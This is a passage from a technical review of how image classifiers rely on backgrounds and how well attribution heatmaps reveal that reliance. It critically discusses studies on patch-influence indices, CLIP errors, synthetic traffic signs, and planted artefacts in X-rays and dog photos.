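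$$\text{A-TSI}=\frac{\frac{1}{n_{\text{out}}}\sum_{k\in\text{out}}\Delta_k}{\frac{1}{n_{\text{in}}}\sum_{k\in\text{in}}\Delta_k},\qquad \text{M-TSI}=\frac{\max_{k\in\text{out}}\Delta_k}{\max_{k\in\text{in}}\Delta_k}$$

A value above 1 means the patches outside the box matter more. The average index has the same form as the outside-inside ratio from the Pascal VOC study, with measured influence in place of LRP scores, and it can miss a small shortcut for the same reason. Suppose the box covers 60 patches with an average influence of 0.004, and the other 136 patches average 0.001. The average index is 0.25, well below 1. But if one of those 136 patches contains a watermark with an influence of 0.06, and the strongest patch in the box has 0.03, the maximum index is 2. Kang and colleagues found ImageNet photographs in which the patches over a watermark were among the most influential, and these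 photographs had high maximum indices.

They compared three transformers with the same architecture but different training. One learned from ImageNet labels. The other two, DINO and MAE, learned without labels. DINO trains a network to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself, and MAE trains a network to fill in missing parts of images. The table gives average indices for the photographs that all three classified correctly.

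| Index | Patches in the box | Labels | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | All sizes | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Maximum | 1–40 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Maximum | 121–160 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Average | All sizes | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Average | 1–40 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Average | 121–160 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

DINO has the lowest value in every row. Kang and colleagues attribute this to its training method, in which one network passes mostly robust features to the other. Training without labels is apparently not enough by itself to produce low values, since MAE scored slightly worse overall than the model trained on labels, and SimCLR did badly in the noise test. The comparison includes only one model for each method, so the explanation for DINO's result is still a guess.

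As the box around the object grows, the maximum index falls and the average index rises in all three models. The researchers interpret the high maximum index for small objects as a sign that models rely more on irrelevant features in those images. Chance probably explains part of the high maximum, because the largest of 160 values tends to exceed the largest of 36 even if all 196 come from the same distribution.

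The rise in the average index may come from redundancy. If a dog fills 140 patches, removing one leaves most of the dog visible, so each patch has little influence. The same applies to a large background such as sea. Removing single patches therefore works well for finding a watermark but may underestimate how much a model uses scenery.

Kang and colleagues also computed the maximum index from Grad-CAM heatmaps. It correlated only weakly with the index from their influence map, which they built by removing patches (0.20 to 0.33 on correctly classified photographs). To find out which map was better, they masked the 20 highest-scoring patches from each. The confidence of the model trained on labels fell by 0.20 with the influence map and by 0.11 with Grad-CAM. This test favours the influence map, because masking patches is similar to how the map was built. The influence map also requires 196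 extra runs of the model for every image.

### Space bars and ping-pong balls

The classes space bar, puck and ping-pong ball had the highest maximum indices in all three models, with averages between 2.56 and 4.99. Kang and colleagues looked through several hundred high-scoring photographs to find out why.

Some of the boxes were inconsistent. In one photograph of a rapeseed field, they enclosed a few individual plants, and in another, the whole field. Sports photographs often included players, and the models tended to use them instead of the ball. Some balls were so small that they filled only one patch. ImageNet also has separate classes for space bars and typewriter keyboards, though their photographs are nearly identical.

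Only the players resemble a shortcut in the usual sense. A space bar is hard to recognise without the surrounding keys, which lie outside its box. If a ball fills one patch, that patch must outrank 195 others to have the highest influence. In an April 2026 version of the paper, Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the indices measure reliance on anything outside the annotated region, which is only a proxy for reliance on spurious features.

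### Groups of patches in CLIP

Agarwal and colleagues reduced the redundancy problem by hiding similar patches together. Their attribution method for CLIP, called cluster-based concept importance (CCI), forms seven groups of patches, so that the sea might be one group and a ship another. If $s$ is the similarity between image and label, and $s_k$ is the similarity with group $k$ hidden, the group's weight is

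$$w_k=\frac{s-s_k}{\sum_j (s-s_j)}$$

Every patch in the group gets this weight as its attribution. For example, suppose the similarity is 0.30. Removing the bird lowers it to 0.24, removing the water lowers it to 0.28, and removing any other group does not lower it. The drops are 0.06 and 0.02, so the bird gets a weight of 0.75 and the water gets 0.25.

A group with many patches can largely determine the outside share even if its weight is small. If the bird covers 30 patches and the water 100, the total attribution is 22.5 on the bird and 25 on the water. The outside share is then 0.53, although hiding the bird lowers the similarity three times as much as hiding the water. Comparing the group weights directly is therefore safer.

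To test the heatmaps, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring pixels with noise in small steps and averaged CLIP's ImageNet accuracy over the steps. A lower average means the heatmap ranked the important pixels higher. The average was 0.18 for their method, 0.25 for the best alternative and 0.34 for Grad-CAM.

### Separating background errors from similar species

The researchers used the method to sort CLIP's mistakes. For each misclassified image, they made a heatmap for CLIP's incorrect label and measured its overlap with the object and with the background. If the heatmap was mainly on the background, they counted the mistake as a background error. If it was mainly on the object, they used the language model GPT-4o to judge from the names of the correct and predicted classes whether people would easily confuse the two.

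This sorting depends on the automatic masks from GroundedSAM. Agarwal and colleagues compared these masks with the object outlines in ImageNet-S, an annotated version of ImageNet, and found an average IoU of 0.93 on 12,419 images. However, they had prompted GroundedSAM for "foreground objects" as well as the named class, so that the mask would also include a distracting object such as a bucket. "Background" therefore means mostly scenery, and a mistake caused by a bucket counts as an error on the object. Studies of detectors suggest that other objects are often the most useful context, so this definition probably excludes much of the useful context.

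Across CounterAnimals, about 6.7% of CLIP's errors were background errors and 60.4% were confusions between similar classes, such as a jaguar labelled as a cheetah. Multiplying each set's error rate by the background's share of its errors gives background errors on 2.0% of all images in the easy set and 3.4% in the hard set. Background errors account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point drop in accuracy from the easy set to the hard set. By this count, using the whole drop to measure background use would give an estimate about ten times too high.

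The method may undercount errors caused by the background, because a heatmap for the wrong label shows what supported that label but not which evidence was missing. Suppose CLIP normally distinguishes two similar birds by their habitat. If one of them appears in an unusual habitat, CLIP may choose the wrong species even though the heatmap is entirely on the bird. The method would count this as confusion between similar species, although the change of background caused it.

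On Waterbirds, Agarwal and colleagues compared their method, CCI, with TextSpan, which splits CLIP's representation of an image into parts that match short descriptions. On misclassified images, the average attention on the background was 0.1639 with CCI and 0.0423 with TextSpan. They take this as evidence that CCI is better at diagnosing background reliance. Mismatched backgrounds cause many errors on Waterbirds, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that they caused these particular errors. Swapping the backgrounds of the same images would have tested this.

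### New backgrounds for 33 classes

Agarwal and colleagues created a benchmark called COVAR to vary the background more systematically. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image editor to place every object in 20 settings, from a desert to a living room. They then made further versions of these 33,000 images, for example by rotating them, showing the object from another angle or making it smaller. The full set has 396,000 images.

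A version of CLIP with 16-pixel patches was about 24% less accurate on average with the new backgrounds. Accuracy hardly changed for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but fell by more than 50% for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels. The researchers traced 15.6% of the errors to the background, more than twice the share on CounterAnimals.

These figures support the suspicion that the method undercounts background errors. CLIP misclassified 47.8% of the edited images, so about 7.5% of all edited images were counted as background errors. That is less than half of the errors added by the editing, although the researchers meant to change only the background. The editing software may have altered some objects slightly, but 41 people gave it an average rating of 4.86 out of 5 for preserving them. The new backgrounds probably also caused many of the remaining errors, even though the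 heatmaps highlighted the object.

The researchers tested 18 versions of CLIP and SigLIP, seven of which are shown in the table. The number after the slash is the patch size in pixels. Background errors per 100 images are the error rate multiplied by the background's share of errors.

| Model and training data | Accuracy | Background's share of errors | Background errors per 100 images | Share with smaller objects |
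|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 47.9% | 14.0% | 7.3 | 38.2% |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5 | 33.9% |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 55.8% | 23.6% | 10.4 | 50.7% |
| ViT-B/16, DataComp | 55.7% | 14.2% | 6.3 | 30.5% |
| SigLIP2-B/32, WebLI | 54.8% | 36.0% | 16.3 | 45.7% |
| ViT-bigG/14, LAION | 61.6% | 17.8% | 6.8 | 32.7% |
| ViT-H/14, DFN (378-pixel input) | 65.2% | 15.9% | 5.5 | 30.4% |

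The two DataComp models have almost the same accuracy, but the one with larger patches makes far more background errors.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that smaller patches consistently reduce reliance on the background. The DataComp models fit this conclusion, as does the RIVAL10 finding that transformers with 32-pixel patches were less sensitive to the foreground than those with 16-pixel patches. But the two smaller OpenAI models differ very little, and on the images with new backgrounds, the one with larger patches has a slightly lower background share. Agarwal and colleagues also credit carefully selected training data, such as DataComp, with reducing reliance on the background, yet a DataComp model has the highest background share of all 18 models when the objects are small.

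They also argue that a larger model is not necessarily more robust, because background errors still make up a substantial share of the largest models' errors. This share can be misleading. The large DFN model has a higher share than the smallest OpenAI model but makes fewer background errors per 100 images, because it makes fewer errors of every kind.

Making the object smaller roughly doubled the background's share of errors in most models. The researchers interpret this as greater reliance on the background, which is plausible when the object is barely visible. But the chance level also rises as objects shrink. The researchers shrank objects by up to eight times, so one that filled the width of a 224-pixel image could end up 28 pixels wide, less than two 16-pixel patches. A heatmap with patches that large can easily miss an object of that size.

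### Background patches that hold information about the object

Transformer classifiers, like the newer detectors, mix information across the image from layer to layer. By the last layer, the features for a patch of sky may include information about the aeroplane next to it, so a patch's position no longer shows which part of the image its features describe.

Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, tested how often this happens. Many classifiers end with a coarse grid of features, average the whole grid and apply a linear classifier to the average. Because the classifier is linear, applying it to each cell and then averaging gives the same class scores:

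$$z=\Theta^\top\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N h_i\Big)+b=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big(\Theta^\top h_i+b\big)$$

Here $h_i$ is the list of features in the $i$-th of $N$ cells, and $\Theta$ and $b$ are the classifier's weights and constants. One can therefore check which class each cell supports. Karjauv counted the ImageNet photographs in which at least one cell outside the object's box gave the correct class the highest score, then repeated the count with the object covered.

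| Model | Type | Object visible | Object covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 34.5% | 28.7% |
| EfficientNet | Convolutional | 55.3% | 24.6% |
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | 55.2% | 34.7% |
| Swin | Transformer | 89.2% | 35.8% |
| MaxViT | Mixed | 90.3% | 37.9% |

Covering the object lowered the figure by 53.4 points for Swin and 52.4 points for MaxViT, which combines convolutions with attention. In many photographs, the background cells had apparently identified the object only because information from the object had reached them. A heatmap of the last layer could mark such a cell, and the outside share would count it as reliance on the background.

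Convolutional networks have the same problem, usually to a lesser degree, because their cells draw on wide, overlapping areas of the image. The figure fell by 31 points for EfficientNet and by 46 points for a small ResNet that Karjauv trained separately. The effect also depends on the task. The figure fell by only about 16 points, from 88.8% to 73.3%, for a classifier of the 80 COCO classes built on a CLIP transformer.

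Correct predictions that remain after the object is covered are a better sign of context use. For basketballs, at least one background cell still gave the correct class in 96% of photographs with Swin and 98% with MaxViT. These cells were often on the players or the court. Basketball was also among the ten classes with the highest maximum index for two of the three models that Kang and colleagues tested, so the same class stands out under two quite different methods.

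Even these figures need some caution, because the cover itself can affect the prediction. In one photograph of a garden spider, a ResNet labelled patches of the web "spider web", but some of them switched to "garden spider" when a solid shape covered the spider. Karjauv then removed the spider with a generative model and put the same shape on the empty web. Some patches again switched to "garden spider".

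The exchange of information between patches may also explain some of the RIVAL10 heatmaps. The heatmaps for CLIP's transformers consistently overlapped least with the objects. This could reflect object information stored in background patches as well as use of the background.

Removing patches at the input avoids the problem because the patches have not yet exchanged information. Whether CCI avoids it depends on where it hides the patches. The main paper describes hiding them in every layer, which would work much like removing them at the input. The supplement by Agarwal and colleagues describes hiding them only in the last block, when the patches of water around a bird may already hold information about the bird.

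## Traffic signs: background attribution when the background is controlled

Nobody knows exactly how strongly backgrounds correlate with labels in ordinary photographs, so it is unclear how much attribution a sound classifier should put on the background. In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) controlled this correlation by rendering their own images of traffic signs. They were testing the common assumption that a classifier is sound if little attribution falls on the background and has learned spurious correlations if much does. Correlating signs with backgrounds usually shifted attribution towards the background, but changing the network or attribution method changed the background's share more.

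### Six versions of the same signs

The rendering software gives each sign realistic dirt and wear, places it in one of 70 urban or 70 natural settings, and adds camera effects such as blur and noise. The researchers made six datasets with the same 82 classes of German signs, of which 25 are circular, 25 triangular, 25 rectangular and seven other shapes. Each dataset has 500 training and 600 test images per class.

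In three of the datasets, the background is correlated with the sign, because each sign appears where German traffic rules make it most likely. Wildlife warnings appear in the countryside, warnings about children appear in towns, and some signs appear in both. In the other three datasets, the software chooses the setting at random. In each group, the camera always faces the sign directly in one dataset, while the viewing angle varies moderately in another and highly in the third.

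The correlation is much weaker than the one in Waterbirds. Knowing whether a scene is urban or natural rules out at most about half of the 82 classes, while the sign itself identifies the class almost perfectly. The background can therefore improve a network's predictions only slightly, so any effect is likely to be small.

The images seem fairly realistic. In *Synset Signset Germany*, Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025) trained a network on images from an earlier version of the software, and it recognised 98.2% of signs in real photographs. The same type of network reached 99.9% when trained on real photographs. However, high accuracy on real signs doesn't guarantee that a network would use real backgrounds the way it uses synthetic ones.

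### The pixel ratio and its two denominators

In their 2025 background study, Sielemann and colleagues compared ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, with two sizes of the newer ConvNeXt. They trained each network on each dataset and made heatmaps with Kernel SHAP and Grad-CAM. They used the same 16,400 test images for all the heatmaps, and these images showed the sign from the front against a correlated background. Differences in object size or mask quality therefore cannot explain differences between the networks.

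The pixel ratio is the positive attribution on the sign divided by the attribution in the whole image. The paper describes the denominator in one place as the absolute value of the attribution and in another as the sum of the positive attribution only. For a map with 60 positive units on the sign, 30 positive units on the background and 30 negative units, the ratio is 60/120 = 0.50 with absolute values and 60/90 = 0.67 with positive scores only.

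*Synset Signset Germany* uses only positive scores, so the later study probably does too. If so, the pixel ratio is one minus the outside share. Standard Grad-CAM has no negative scores, so the two definitions give the same result for it.

### Network and method mattered more than the background

The table gives the mean pixel ratio for networks trained on images with the camera facing the sign.

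| Network | Kernel SHAP, random backgrounds | Kernel SHAP, correlated | Grad-CAM, random backgrounds | Grad-CAM, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | 0.6589 | 0.6333 | 0.5466 | 0.5873 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.6365 | 0.6191 | 0.8153 | 0.6869 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.7418 | 0.7312 | 0.9185 | 0.9042 |

With Kernel SHAP, training on correlated backgrounds lowered the ratio by 0.026 for ConvNeXt-Small, the largest drop for any network or camera setting. ResNet-50 stayed between 0.730 and 0.742 on all six datasets. Its ratio was 0.08 to 0.11 higher than that of either ConvNeXt trained on the same data, a gap at least three times as large as any effect of the correlation.

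Grad-CAM gave quite different results. Correlated backgrounds lowered the ratio by 0.128 for ConvNeXt-Tiny but raised it by 0.041 for ConvNeXt-Small. Switching from Kernel SHAP to Grad-CAM changed the ratio of a single trained network by as much as 0.20, and it reversed which of the two ConvNeXts seemed to use more background.

Low resolution is unlikely to explain this disagreement. The researchers' Kernel SHAP maps divide the image into a 7 by 7 grid of blocks, each 32 pixels wide. Grad-CAM and its relatives typically start from a grid of 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*), so the Grad-CAM maps were probably about as coarse.

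Sielemann and colleagues also report that the ratio is lower in networks with more parameters. This is true with Grad-CAM, but with Kernel SHAP, the larger ConvNeXt has a higher ratio than the smaller one on all six datasets.

The paper calls the effect of correlated backgrounds significant because the 95% confidence intervals are narrow, at most ±0.0035 for Kernel SHAP. These intervals reflect only variation between images. Each ratio comes from a single trained network, and retraining it from a different random start might change the ratio by as much as the correlation did. The consistent direction of the effect is better evidence, since correlated backgrounds lowered the ratio in eight of nine comparisons with Kernel SHAP and seven of nine with Grad-CAM.

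### Why ResNet-50 might score differently

Part of the gap between networks may come from how they react to hidden blocks. Kernel SHAP replaces blocks of the image with zeros, which networks rarely see in training. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches of ImageNet photographs and found that a ResNet-50 soon switched to unrelated classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", even when the patches were unimportant. A vision transformer mostly kept its original predictions when they dropped the same patches from its input.

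Such reactions can distort a heatmap. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show that hiding irrelevant patches of a brain scan changed a model's prediction from "tumor" to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. When they corrected the model's outputs for this bias, SHAP ranked the important regions more accurately.

Nobody has tested whether hidden blocks affect ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt differently on the traffic signs. Even if they do, this cannot fully explain why ResNet-50 had the highest ratio, because it also had the highest ratio with Grad-CAM, which does not hide any blocks.

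The networks may also use different amounts of the image. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, searched for the smallest set of pixels that was enough for a model to give its original label. On average, large ConvNeXt models needed 5% to 8% of the image and ResNet-152 models 13% to 14%. The pixels were sometimes in completely different places for different models, as in a photograph of a seashell where one ResNet used a different part of the image from the others. This method also replaces the other pixels with zeros, so some of the difference may again come from how the models react to the masking.

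### Attribution from recognising the outline

As with any object, some attribution just outside the sign may come from its outline. The outline is especially useful here because a network that recognizes a sign as triangular can rule out more than half of the 82 classes.

To test this, Sielemann and colleagues trained networks on signs of a single shape, so the outline couldn't help to tell the classes apart. The pixel ratio was 0.03 to 0.08 higher than for networks trained on all the signs and tested on the same shape. The increase was largest for triangular signs, where ConvNeXt-Small went from 0.58 to 0.66. The backgrounds were correlated with the classes in both cases, so the increase didn't come from removing that correlation.

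The explanation is plausible, but the single-shape networks also had a smaller task. They learned 25 classes from 12,500 images, while the others learned 82 classes from 41,000. Training a network on 25 classes of mixed shapes would show whether the smaller task alone raises the ratio.

The ratio also differed between shapes for a single network, with rectangular signs highest and triangular signs lowest. The researchers repeated this comparison with smaller blocks to check whether the coarse grid was responsible, and the order stayed the same. However, evenly spread attribution would produce the same order if the signs are about equally wide and tall, because a triangle fills half of the box around it, a circle about 79% and an upright rectangle all of it.

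The smaller blocks also lowered the ratio overall, although one might expect a finer grid to separate the sign from its surroundings more cleanly. Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) argue in *MorphoSHAP* that changing the units of a Shapley method changes the explanation. Pixel ratios from 32-pixel and 8-pixel blocks are therefore not comparable.

Attribution to outlines is also a problem for tests that treat all background attribution as a mistake. Domeniconi and colleagues placed circles, squares and triangles on busy cartoon scenes and chose the scenes in the same way for every class, so the scenes held no information about the label. They count any background attribution as an error in the heatmap. But if a network recognises triangles by their edges, a faithful heatmap would include some pixels just outside the triangles.

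Image quality can also affect the ratio. In *Synset Signset Germany*, strong motion blur lowered the ratio from 0.74 to 0.58 for a network trained on real photographs. This drop was about six times the largest effect of correlated backgrounds measured with Kernel SHAP. The paper interprets the lower ratio as a worse explanation, but blur also spreads the sign's colours across its border, so some of the attribution may have moved outside the mask without the network relying more on the background.

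### What correlated backgrounds did to accuracy

Sielemann and colleagues also tested whether the networks benefited from the correlated backgrounds. The table shows the effect of training on correlated backgrounds instead of random ones. The ratios are from Kernel SHAP. The accuracies are averages over three training runs, measured on test images with the same camera variation as the training images.

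| Network | Camera variation | Change in pixel ratio | Accuracy on correlated test images (points) | Accuracy on random test images (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | None | −0.026 | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| ConvNeXt-Small | Medium | −0.021 | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| ConvNeXt-Small | High | −0.005 | +0.01 | −0.08 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | None | −0.017 | +0.01 | −0.05 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Medium | −0.012 | +0.01 | −0.04 |
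| ConvNeXt-Tiny | High | −0.014 | +0.03 | −0.07 |
| ResNet-50 | None | −0.011 | +0.02 | −0.03 |
| ResNet-50 | Medium | −0.006 | +0.03 | −0.04 |
| ResNet-50 | High | +0.003 | +0.04 | −0.01 |

Correlated training raised accuracy in all nine cases when the test images had the same correlation, and lowered it in all nine when the test backgrounds were random. A permutation test on the gains gave a p-value of 0.0001, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Every network scored above 99%, and the gains were only 0.01 to 0.04 percentage points, or 5 to 20 more correct answers on 49,200 test images.

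These gains are evidence against the assumption that a better classifier always has less attribution on the background. For example, with the camera facing the sign, both ConvNeXts had slightly more Kernel SHAP attribution on the background after correlated training and were slightly more accurate on correlated test images.

The researchers conclude, partly because ResNet-50's pixel ratio hardly changed, that the network could not get much help from the background. The accuracies don't support this very well. ResNet-50 gained more on correlated test images than either ConvNeXt at every level of camera variation, although the differences are too small to rank the networks with confidence. ConvNeXt-Small had the largest loss on random backgrounds, 0.08 points, with high camera variation, where its pixel ratio changed least.

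The change in the ratio therefore does not track the change in accuracy, possibly because accuracies above 99% leave little room for differences. A more sensitive measure would be the change in a network's confidence when the same sign is moved to another background.

The third factor in the study, camera variation, had no clear effect on the ratio. The researchers had expected varied angles to draw attribution to the sign's border, where the distortion is visible. With random backgrounds and Kernel SHAP, the ratio fell slightly for ConvNeXt-Small as the variation increased but rose slightly for ConvNeXt-Tiny.

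### When using the background is legitimate

As with the bicycles and riders in street scenes, using the background is legitimate if its link to the label also holds where people use the model and the benefit outweighs the errors in exceptional cases. Wildlife warnings are placed on country roads under German traffic rules, so the link is real and fairly stable there. It could cause errors when a sign stands in an unusual place or in a country with different rules.

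Whether the link between sign and background is worth using depends on how often it fails. For ConvNeXt-Small with the camera facing the sign, correlated training raised accuracy by about 0.01 points when the link held and lowered it by about 0.03 when backgrounds were random. It would therefore raise overall accuracy if fewer than about a quarter of signs had random backgrounds. These rounded figures are too small to base a decision on, but the same calculation works for larger effects. The danger of each error also matters, since missing a warning sign in an unexpected place may be worse than making several ordinary mistakes.

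In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) argue against treating every frequent pairing of object and background as spurious, because this ignores how much context can help. They compared classifiers trained and tested on full images with ones trained and tested on crops around the object, which contain much less background.

| Dataset | Role of the background | Full image | Crop |
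|---|---|---|---|
| Fungi | Related to the species' habitat | 47.6% | 45.0% |
| Stanford Dogs | No obvious role | 72.4% | 77.5% |
| Spawrious (dog breeds) | Link changes between training and testing | 37.9% | 94.3% |

Cropping slightly lowered accuracy for fungi, which often grow in particular habitats, and raised it by 56 points for the Spawrious dogs, whose backgrounds had become misleading. The gain on Stanford Dogs suggests that cropping can add about 5 points even when the background doesn't matter much, perhaps because the object appears larger. This is far too little to explain the gain on Spawrious. The drop for fungi is less certain evidence that the background helped, since the software also had more trouble finding the fungi.

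Janouskova and colleagues then combined the two classifiers by choosing the more confident answer, adjusting for how clearly the software had detected an object. The combination scored 48.2% on fungi, slightly better than the full image alone, but only 83.0% on Spawrious, about 11 points below the crop. Evidently, this method can still choose a confident answer based on a misleading background.

### Changed backgrounds in real photographs

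*Lost in Context* (Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison using photographs of objects from nine broad ImageNet classes. It tests networks on the original backgrounds, on backgrounds taken from other photographs, and on backgrounds altered by effects such as fog or blur. It then measures the outside share, which it calls context attribution.

Replacing the background lowered accuracy much more than altering it did. An ordinary ResNet-50 was 95.9% accurate on the original photographs, 89.6% with a background from the same class and 83.8% with one from a random class. With fog, snow, blur, noise or pixelation applied to the background, its accuracy was between 92.5% and 94.1%. These effects are far larger than those for the traffic signs, presumably because the objects are harder to recognise and the backgrounds contain more information about them.

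The heatmaps changed much less than the accuracy. On correctly classified images, the context attribution stayed about the same whether the background was original, from the same class or from another class. It was higher on misclassified images, by about 20% for replaced backgrounds and 10% for altered ones. If the new background caused some of the mistakes, it should raise the context attribution, since the heatmaps explain the label the network chose. But difficult images may also produce more scattered heatmaps for other reasons.

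With a plain black background, more than 30% of the attribution still fell outside the object, and the share was similar when the background was noise or a constant average colour. Adhikari and colleagues see this as a fault in the attribution methods, because these backgrounds contain no information. Some of it may instead come from the object's outline, which is very clear against black, and some from coarse maps that spill over the object's edge. Whatever the cause, 30% of the attribution can fall outside the object when there is no scenery for the model to use, so a share of 40% on an ordinary photograph doesn't mean that 40% of the evidence came from the background.

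Context attribution was also about the same whether objects covered less than a fifth of the image or 30% to 50% of it. The researchers conclude that object size has little effect on how much a model uses context. *Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025) varied the size, position and background of ImageNet objects and reached the opposite conclusion. Most of the models it tested relied heavily on the background when the object was small and far from the centre. The two studies used different images and models. They also measured different things, and a heatmap can look much the same while the model's dependence on the background changes.

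## X-rays and dog photographs with planted artefacts: finding an unknown shortcut

The traffic-sign researchers knew what to look for in the heatmaps because they had linked the signs to their backgrounds themselves, but a developer checking a finished model usually doesn't know what to look for. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that it relies on a tag that the hospital adds to some of the images. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that heatmaps mostly could not reveal such a shortcut to someone who had not thought of it.

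### Planting a tag, stripes or a blur

The study covered three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and identifying ten breeds of dog in photographs. For each task, the researchers trained some networks on ordinary images and others on sets in which only one class had a planted artefact. The artefact was a small tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes or a blur over the background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on images of children in the pre-puberty group.

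To check whether a network used the artefact, the researchers computed what they call the spurious score. They took images without the artefact that the network had not assigned to the marked class, added the artefact, and counted how many moved to that class:

$$\text{spurious score}=P\big(f(x^{+})=j\;\big|\;f(x)\neq j\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the predicted class for image $x$, $x^{+}$ is the same image with the artefact, and $j$ is the marked class. Suppose a network assigns 200 untagged X-rays to age groups other than pre-puberty, and adding a tag changes its prediction to pre-puberty for 180 of them. Its score is then 0.90.

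The researchers counted a network as reliant if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three artefacts. The score comes from editing images, so they knew which networks relied on an artefact without needing a heatmap. The thresholds leave out moderate reliance, so the results describe fairly extreme cases, which should be the easiest to detect.

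### Three ways to compare the heatmaps

Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps using the structural similarity index, a standard measure of how alike two images look. Identical images score 1, and unrelated photographs score below 0.005. The researchers treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

One of the three comparisons, detection, uses an image that contains the artefact. It compares the heatmap from a network that relies on the artefact with an ideal heatmap that marks only the artefact. High similarity means that the attribution method works when the user knows what to look for.

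The cause-for-concern measure covers the case where an engineer doesn't know about the artefact and inspects only images without it. It compares the heatmaps for these images from a network that relies on the artefact with those from a normal network. Despite the name, a high value means that the heatmaps are similar, so nothing looks wrong to the engineer.

The false alarm measure compares the same two networks on images with the artefact. If the value is high, the normal network's heatmaps look much like those of the network that relies on the artefact, and the engineer may wrongly suspect the normal network of relying on it too.

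The table gives the results for bone age. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that passes back only positive values.

| Method | Tag: detection | Tag: cause for concern | Tag: false alarm | Blur: detection | Blur: cause for concern | Blur: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
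| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

### Tags that show up whether or not the network uses them

All four methods marked the tag reasonably well when the network relied on it. Detection scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.76 for knee X-rays and from 0.71 to 0.88 for dog photographs. For stripes on the hand X-rays, they ranged from 0.59 to 0.89.

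The heatmaps of normal networks marked the tag too. When Adebayo and colleagues compared them with the same ideal heatmap, the values were 0.41 to 0.63 for X-rays and 0.73 to 0.81 for dogs. For dogs, the plain gradient gave 0.76 for networks that did not rely on the tag and 0.71 for those that did. In that case, a highlighted tag was almost useless as evidence that a network relied on it. Clark and colleagues later found much the same for watermarks.

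The similarity index may inflate both sets of figures. The ideal heatmap for a small tag is blank nearly everywhere, and the index counts two blank areas as alike, so any heatmap with large blank areas could get a fairly good score, whatever it shows at the tag.

The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. For networks trained with the tag, three of the four methods had values between 0.32 and 0.42 across the three tasks, which is weak similarity on the researchers' scale. So the heatmaps of reliant and normal networks differed even on images without the tag. The researchers still conclude that no one would get a warning from the heatmaps. This is reasonable in practice, since the engineer has no normal network for comparison and the difference may not point towards a tag. But the tables do not show how much the heatmaps of two normal networks differ, so it is unclear whether a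 value such as 0.37 is unusual.

Guided backpropagation had much higher values, between 0.64 and 0.75. Earlier work found that its heatmaps depend very little on a network's later layers, which probably explains why they look similar for different networks. A method that ignored the network completely would score 1 on both the cause-for-concern and false alarm measures, so it would miss every shortcut and also raise false alarms.

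### Why background blur is harder

Detection scores for the blur were only 0.13 to 0.21 for bone age, 0.13 to 0.31 for knees and 0.29 to 0.35 for dogs. Blurring the background changed these networks' predictions more than 85% of the time, but their heatmaps barely resembled one that marked the background. Guided backpropagation was the best method for detecting the tag on hand X-rays and the worst for detecting the blur.

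Unlike a tag, which sits in one place, a blur is a lack of detail across the whole background. Gradient heatmaps tend to highlight edges, and a blurred area has few of them. The network may also recognise the blur from a few small areas, and then even a faithful heatmap would not mark the whole background. In either case, a network that depends heavily on the background could have a low share of its attribution outside the object.

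The blur result is less certain than these figures suggest, because another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays. The paper does not explain the difference, but its conclusions match the lower values, which are also in line with those for knees and dogs. The stripe figures also need some caution because they come from the same set of tables as the higher blur values.

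### What 200 people made of the explanations

A similarity index can't show whether a person would notice a problem, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers told only one of two randomly assigned groups that the models might rely on artefacts. Participants then rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

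Some participants saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw either SmoothGrad heatmaps, concept scores from a method called TCAV, or training-image rankings. Concept scores measure how strongly a class depends on a feature that the user defines with example images. Training-image rankings list the images that most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Reliant model, not told | Reliant model, told |
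|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
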